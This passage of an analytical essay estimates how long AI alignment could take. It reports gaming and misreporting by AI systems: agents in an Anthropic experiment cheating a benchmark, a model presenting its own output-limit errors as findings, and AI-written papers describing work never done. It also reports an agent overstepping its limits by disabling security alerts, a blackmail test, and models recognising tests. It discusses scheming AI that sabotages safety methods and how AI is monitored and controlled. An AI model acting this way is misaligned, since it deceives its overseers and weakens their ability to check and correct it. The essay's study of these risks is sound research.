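LeCun expected mistakes with AI, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. Engineers could correct those designs because the accidents left most of the world unharmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would be different. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats Yudkowsky's view that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve alignment. It adds that three hundred years without retries would very likely end with researchers agreeing on a wrong answer.

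A calculation with illustrative figures shows why the chance to retry could matter more than the number of years available. Suppose each attempt takes ten years and has a one in five chance of success. Ten attempts in a century would give an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the first failure is fatal, the chance is 20 per cent, and waiting 300 years improves it only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime. In that case, the forecaster needs to estimate how likely researchers are to succeed on the first attempt, which can't be worked out from the average of past durations.

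Yudkowsky and Soares support their argument with the history of astronomy. By AD 500 scholars had agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and most later scholars rejected Copernicus's alternative. Scientists changed their minds only after Galileo used a telescope to see moons circling Jupiter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers tend to hold on to a wrong theory until the evidence against it is overwhelming. With superintelligence, they argue, that evidence would be a catastrophe that left no one to learn from it.

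The Galileo example is good evidence that a mistake can survive centuries of thinking. It is weaker evidence that researchers need retries, because better observation can sometimes replace trial and error. Astronomers learned from Galileo's telescope, a new instrument, without having to survive a failed attempt first. Even so, the discovery of Jupiter's moons did not prove that the Earth circles the Sun, because the moons also fitted Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

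Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is the nearest thing alignment research has to a telescope. Its prospects are mixed. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to fully understand how models work, but now focuses on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. The need for interpretability is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside.

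The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems first, and that they have already had many retries. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in a fictional test of models too weak for it to be catastrophic, then worked out the cause. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI publishes such cases so that others can examine them.

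Current results are fairly encouraging too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where lower is better. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

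But some failures may depend on power. A system with a goal its developers would forbid gains nothing by resisting them while they can easily stop it. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore little evidence of how a much stronger system with the same goals would behave. OpenAI also reports that test environments realistic enough for one generation of models may be recognisably artificial to the next. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests erred in the safer direction, but the result surprised the researchers. OpenAI concludes that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

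Retries also help only if developers take the time to use them. In December 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this delay substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic took about six months to get from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. It kept developing models during that time, but a company that had to stop work for that long could lose its entire lead, which is a concrete example of Bengio's worry about having less time to react.

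### Governing something stronger

Law works partly because the people it governs are not much stronger than those who enforce it. H. L. A. Hart included this "approximate equality" among the basic facts that make law necessary and possible. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, and nearly everyone gains from accepting limits. Hart observed that states are much less equal than people, which is one reason international law cannot rely on sanctions as domestic law does.

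*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives several reasons why punishment might not control very capable AI agents. Developers may be unwilling to build in penalties that cost them business. People may be unable to disable or destroy an agent more capable than they are. The threat of punishment might also not deter the agent, because its motives could be unlike those of a person or a company.

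Deterrence works on an agent that cares only about consequences if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If the gain is £100 and the fine is £1,000, any chance of punishment above 10 per cent is enough. But an agent that can hide 19 out of 20 violations faces an expected fine of only £50, so it breaks the rule. A fine of £3,000 would deter it, but only if it minds losing money and somebody can make it pay.

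Kolt's alternative, taken from Hart, is an agent that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct and would obey it without the threat of punishment. He calls building one "a tall order", partly because researchers would have to distinguish real commitment from behaviour that only looks like it. If they succeeded, unequal power would matter much less. But success would depend on training whose effects carry over to new situations, including those in which the agent could break the law and get away with it.

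LeCun's solution was to build AI systems that police other AI systems. He expected a specialised machine to beat a general one with similar computing power. This approach would rely on equality among machines instead of between people and machines, but somebody would still have to align the policing systems. When LeCun suggested that AI could also set the objectives of other AI, Bengio replied that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased. Kolt thinks AI oversight of other AI is worth developing and notes that developers have used AI systems for safety testing for several years, but he does not consider the approach easy or free of risk.

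Corporations and governments are the best historical test of whether law can govern something more powerful than an individual. Kolt describes the law's record with them as "mixed". For example, Congress passed its first general law against monopolies in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil 21 years later. The fossil-fuel case has taken much longer. If Russell's dating is right, the companies foresaw global warming around 1970, yet carbon emissions were still reaching record levels in the mid-2020s. Corporate power only partly explains this, because billions of people want cheap energy.

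Corporations are also easier to govern than a superintelligent AI would be, because they depend on people, who can resign, go to prison or talk to journalists. Both corporations and AI systems can influence the rules that apply to them. Companies lobby, and Anthropic invited several Claude models to help write Claude's constitution. Kolt notes that the models often supplied the first draft.

### What people learn before they meet the law

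Most people obey most laws without thinking about the courts. Parents, teachers and friends have been correcting them for about eighteen years by the time they are adults. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that developers have largely overlooked this process. They usually treat values as something they can extract from people's heads or from documents and put into a model. Hadfield thinks values come from groups, whose members coordinate on shared judgements of what is acceptable through institutions ranging from conversations round a fire to supreme courts. People also help to maintain these norms by criticising or excluding wrongdoers who have not harmed them personally.

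In an earlier paper, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell wanted machines to have the skill of reading norms, which Hadfield now calls "normative competence". She thinks any of her listeners could enter any society, past or present, and work out what it accepts by watching how others behave and what they punish. A machine would have to keep watching, because norms can change quickly, as they did with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Her group is testing whether AI agents learn the rules of a simulated community better if they pay special attention to punishment. Some of these are "silly rules", which have no direct benefit but help to maintain the community's system of norms.

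Hadfield also doubts that a written constitution alone can align an AI system. Terms such as "due process" are deliberately general, and courts need procedures for settling what they mean. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when AI models applied written rules. In one example, Claude Haiku 5.5 checked a response that encouraged a user to give melatonin to a ten-year-old and did not suggest seeing a doctor. The model found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it checked OpenAI's full specification, which contains that rule.

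All the models tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and the inconsistency almost always made them more lenient. Clearer rules and further training helped. Human judges can also overlook a rule in a long statute, but the losing party can appeal. An AI company that trains a model on such judgements needs an equivalent way to catch errors.

Language models learn many human norms from text before their alignment training begins, but that text includes science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. Adding about 12,000 stories about AI characters with good judgement and healthy psychological habits cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Children learn from stories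 too, but they also depend on people who will be upset if they lie, whereas a model can read about disapproval without having anything to lose from it.

Hadfield's account implies different durations for different parts of the work. Researchers might train normative competence within a few years, since models already have much of it. Building institutions for machines could take longer. Courts are too slow for agents that act thousands of times a minute, so Hadfield proposes digital services that AI systems could consult about whether an action is acceptable. She also suggests using citizen juries in alignment to judge which behaviour is acceptable. A service based on existing laws and courts could be ready fairly soon, but people might take decades to accept its decisions as legitimate, as they have with other new institutions. Because norms keep changing, the service would also need permanent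 upkeep.

A listener worried that institutions run partly by AI could drift from what people want. Hadfield replied that AI systems can follow human institutions without voting or sitting on juries. But she conceded that societies have given corporations extensive legal rights and failed to develop institutions that can control the most powerful corporations. This is a serious problem for her account, because a group struggles to maintain its norms if it cannot punish or exclude a member who breaks them.

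### How each difference affects the forecast

The differences between people and machines that should make alignment research faster are best supported for current models, while most of those that should make it slower matter more as systems grow more powerful. It is therefore reasonable to expect that finding methods that work for one generation of models will take much less time than reforms of law or custom did, at least while people can still notice and correct mistakes. There is much less reason to expect that methods that keep working as models grow more powerful will be found soon.

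| Difference from governing people | Effect on expected duration | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can retrain a system without its consent and test many copies | Shorter | Strong for current models |
| Training in one situation may not carry over to others | Longer | Strong that this happens, weak on how to predict it |
| Models learn human norms from text before alignment training | Shorter | Moderate, since they also learn from stories about dangerous AIs |
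| Weaker systems fail before stronger ones exist | Shorter | Strong for faults that weak systems show, weak for faults that depend on power |
| One failure by a very powerful system could be irreversible | Longer, and success is less certain however long the work takes | Theoretical argument, with no direct test |
| Systems can recognise tests and reason without writing it down | Longer, because confirming success takes more work | Moderate |
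| A system may be stronger than the people overseeing it | Longer | Moderate for corporations, theoretical for AI |
| Courts and juries cannot yet judge conduct at machine speed | Longer | Weak, because research on alternatives is at an early stage |
| More powerful systems and close competition leave less time to react | No change in the work needed, but less time to do it | Moderate for competition, theoretical for very powerful systems |

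## Whether AI research makes historical durations obsolete

Biologists took 13 years to work out the genetic code, and British campaigners took 46 to end colonial slavery. If AI systems do most of the research on alignment, it could take far less time than these human precedents suggest. An AI researcher works day and night, and a company can run thousands of copies of it without training each one. On this argument, AI could fit centuries of human research into a few years, and forecasts based on human precedents will be too long by a factor of ten or more.

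Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many heads of AI companies hold some version of this view. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

The argument is sound for work that goes faster with more labour, such as writing code, searching the literature or trying thousands of variations on a proof. But other work has to wait, because nobody can study a new model until it has finished training, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, the serial depth that Trammell describes. People also have to decide what they want AI systems to do. If the endpoint includes rules that the public accepts, people need time to hear about them, argue and perhaps vote.

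### How much the slow part limits the gain

Suppose human researchers would need 40 years to complete a programme. AI does 80 per cent of the work 20 times faster, and the remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before. The first 32 years shrink to 1.6, the other eight stay as they were, and the programme takes 9.6 years. Most of the work runs 20 times faster, but the whole programme runs only about four times faster. In general,

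new duration = old duration × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who studied how much a program gains from extra processors. The table applies it to the 40-year programme.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | 100 times faster |
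|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 24 years | 21 years | 20.2 years |
| 80 per cent | 14.4 years | 9.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 95 per cent | 9.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 99 per cent | 8.3 years | 2.4 years | 0.8 years |

If AI speeds up 80 per cent of the work in a 40-year research programme, the remaining work still takes eight years. Doing the sped-up work 100 times faster instead of 20 times faster saves little more than a year. Keeping the speed at 20 times but raising the share of work sped up to 95 per cent saves almost six years. A forecaster therefore learns more from finding out which work AI cannot speed up than from measuring how fast it does the rest.

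The formula assumes that the slow work and the fast work happen one after the other. If they can overlap completely, the programme takes eight years. The slow part may also shrink. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the claim that AI will not cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years. They agree that trials are a bottleneck, but ask whether drug testing could be made faster. AI might similarly design experiments so well that alignment researchers need fewer of them. Halving the eight slow years would reduce the total from 9.6 years to 5.6, while speeding up the fast work further could save at most 1.6 years. However, fast research can also create slow work, since somebody may have to check all the results.

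### What AI has done to mathematics

The best evidence that AI can shorten historical research durations comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, so the pace rose more than sixtyfold over the average for that period, in which no year had more than four solutions. At the rate Davidson derived from the human record, about one conjecture in 170 each year, we would expect 0.3 solutions in six months. The two lists of problems differ, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold gap.

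Some of these problems had been open for decades or longer. In November 2026 Anthropic published Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, which Olah used as a mark of difficulty. As therandomarchivist describes in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, the seventy-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

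People who knew the record of human mathematics expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer than it did. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 one week before it appeared. Only six months had passed since a language model first solved a fairly famous problem, so forecasters had almost no record of AI mathematics to work from.

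These successes are weaker evidence of how long any one problem will last. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems, which took its model an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. But it had tried about 4,000, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*, and it counted only 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. A company that tries thousands of problems at once will solve the ones that suit AI first, while alignment is a single problem that nobody can swap for an easier one. Yudkowsky answers that the Riemann hypothesis can't be a product of this selection, because people had named it in advance as the warning sign to watch for. That makes it much better evidence than the other 31.

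AI has sped up solving mathematical problems more than understanding the solutions. The October papers came from a few weeks' work, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to work out what the breakthroughs are and how the model made them. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) predicts that people could do many new things with the ideas if they understood them, though they could also leave the understanding to AI. That would be fine for many purposes, but anyone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous system would want to know why the safety argument works.

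Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. It confirms that an argument proves the statement as written, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians meant. That is usually a small job in mathematics, because mathematicians agreed on the statement long before anyone proved it, but in alignment, finding a statement worth proving may be most of the work.

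### How much AI has sped up its own development

Alignment research is more like other AI research than like number theory, and AI has sped up AI research less. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Even if the work that Claude led had taken no time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times, although this calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

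METR's estimate of how much AI research and development has sped up inside Anthropic covers both kinds of help. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports the estimate as about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as three. If alignment research sped up by the same amount overall, a 40-year programme would take 21 years, or 13 at the upper figure. That would be a large gain, but far less than fitting centuries of work into a few years. The estimate may also soon be out of date, since a share that rises from 1 to 26 per cent in six months gives little reason to assume that the speed-up will stay the same.

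### Tasks without an answer key

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The experimenters gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, whose results the agents could not have seen. Each agent had six days and computing credits. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that each also had $3,000 to spend on running the model. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

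The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up the machines and run hundreds of experiments without help, and some of their early ideas impressed the reviewers. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, on the basis of poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed course. Their automated reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. They also stopped with more than half of the money unspent, so a shortage of resources does not explain the result.

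Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The experimenters acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed.

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, from designing charts to planning research projects. Its October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that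 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An alignment researcher who made the same mistake could report that a system never plans deception when the test had cut off its output too early for such a plan to appear.

None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although the two strongest lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks and stuck with their first attempts. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch had also removed basic charting tasks because a model could already do them acceptably. The models still fall short of Epoch's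 standard, but it would be unsafe to assume that they will for decades.

### Which parts of alignment research are checkable

Alignment research could speed up like mathematics or lag like Epoch's open-ended tasks, depending on how much of it can be scored. Some of it clearly can be, since the automated system at Anthropic that reduced ten faults had a benchmark for each one.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares AI with human researchers more directly. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect answers, a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus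 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days. Their work totaled about 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the training set-up the company uses for real products. Some of the agents also looked for ways to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught this and discarded the result. The experiment is good evidence that AI can shorten the search for a method once people have chosen a measure of success, but people also had to notice when a high score came from cheating.

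Each endpoint for alignment research requires a different mix of work, so automation could help with some more than others. It could help most with one-generation methods, because researchers can measure how often a current model misbehaves, change its training and measure again. It could help less with scaling methods, because a method that works on small models may do nothing for large ones. A settled theory could arrive surprisingly fast if somebody expressed it as a theorem, because AI is now better at proving theorems than at most other research. Until then, the work is conceptual, and researchers have no known answers to check it against.

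Upkeep depends heavily on institutions and norms, so AI would shorten it least. The earlier first guess for a change in norms was about 45 years from the start of organised effort. If AI could do a fifth of that work 20 times faster, by drafting rules or modelling their effects, the change would still take about 36 years. Change could come sooner if AI frightened people into acting quickly, as other crises have, but AI research would have contributed little to that speedup.

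The same division threatens alignment research in a less obvious way. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of making better AI. Whether a new model is more capable is easier to test than whether it is safe. In a hypothetical case, building superintelligence and learning to align it would each take people 40 years, starting at the same time. If AI did 95 per cent of the building work and 80 per cent of the alignment work 20 times faster than people, superintelligence would arrive after 3.9 years and the methods to align it after 9.6. Alignment research would be about four times faster than without AI, but it would still finish almost six years too late.

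### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured, but said that success was not guaranteed.

The four-year target came from a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run it on a very large scale, not from a reference class. The team wanted a training method that would work on tasks too hard for people to judge. It would check the resulting system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and by examining the system's internal workings. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its checks caught them. Human researchers had to do only the first part of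 the work, so the target was largely a forecast of when AI could take over the rest.

The team lasted ten months. In December 2023 it published the weak-to-strong test that Anthropic's agents later worked on. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 per cent. This was an ordinary planning failure of the sort Kahneman and Tversky describe, because the plan covered the scientific difficulties but not the dispute inside the company that ended it.

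The forecast about AI labour has held up better. In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space.

OpenAI will very probably miss its original deadline of July 2027, since even the automated researcher that the plan needed is not due until 2028. But missing the deadline would not show that the historical analogies were right. If researchers reached the goal in 2032, the four-year target would have been five years too early, and the date of about 2060 suggested by past changes in norms would have been about 28 years too late.

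### Trusting AI to align AI

The Superalignment plan relied on people being able to trust an automated researcher's findings about whether AI can be trusted. Leike had argued in 2022 that this was feasible because judging research is usually easier than producing it. Alignment research has no equivalent of Lean, which makes checking a mathematical proof far easier than writing one. A dishonest AI that submitted a thousand false proofs would only waste time, because Lean would reject them all.

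In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith thinks that people have a real chance of doing so but could easily fail. If an AI isn't working against its users, the difficulty is evaluating its work. People can check what it produces, for instance by repeating an experiment, or examine how it was trained and how it reasons. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about experimental alignment research, because it resembles other experimental science that companies have strong commercial reasons to learn to check. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as arguments about how a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, because experiments rarely settle such arguments and experts disagree about the existing ones. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using the results, such as better ways to detect deception, to decide how far to trust AI with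 the conceptual work.

A scheming AI could also hold back its best ideas or leave a hidden flaw in a safety method. Carlsmith thinks people could still get useful work from such an AI by monitoring it closely, but he would much rather not depend on it. He also allows for failures unrelated to trust. AI may become good at building more powerful AI before it becomes good at alignment, or companies may give safety work too little time and money.

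Some critics consider honest mistakes a bigger danger than sabotage. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that early AI researchers will probably produce work that looks convincing but is wrong, and that people will rely on it when they build superintelligence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also expects problems even if the AIs aren't scheming. Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* and denies that any output of a powerful AI could be both simple enough for people to check and useful enough to save the world. Carlsmith's plan relies instead on a series of smaller results that people can check, each of which makes the next one easier to judge. The main dispute is whether such a series exists all the way to superintelligence, which nobody has tested.

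Results from current systems give Wentworth's worry some support. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the specialists who supplied the problems, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. The most common failure was describing work that the systems had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs, and in 21 the system had narrowed the question without saying so. More time did not help, as the two slowest systems named in the report worked for an average of 14 and 20 hours per problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra had the best results with a median of 1.3 hours.

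GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect a bias toward its own work. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Training carries a related risk. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model's successor is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A laboratory that used AI graders to select alignment research could end up with work that the graders rate highly, whether or not it helps with alignment.

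Adding more AI reviewers may not solve this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If the ten are copies that all miss the same flaws, the chance is still 30 per cent. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but a field staffed by copies of two or three models would have much less variety.

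Fabricated experiments are the easier kind of error to deal with, since anyone who has the logs can compare them with the paper. But checking takes time, which lengthens the forecast. In the 40-year programme, AI reduced 32 years of work to 1.6. If people have to check that work, and checking takes a tenth of the time they would have needed to do it themselves, it adds 3.2 years and the programme takes 12.8 years instead of 9.6. If checking takes half the time, the total is 25.6 years. A company that is a few months ahead of its rivals would be under great pressure to skip the checking.
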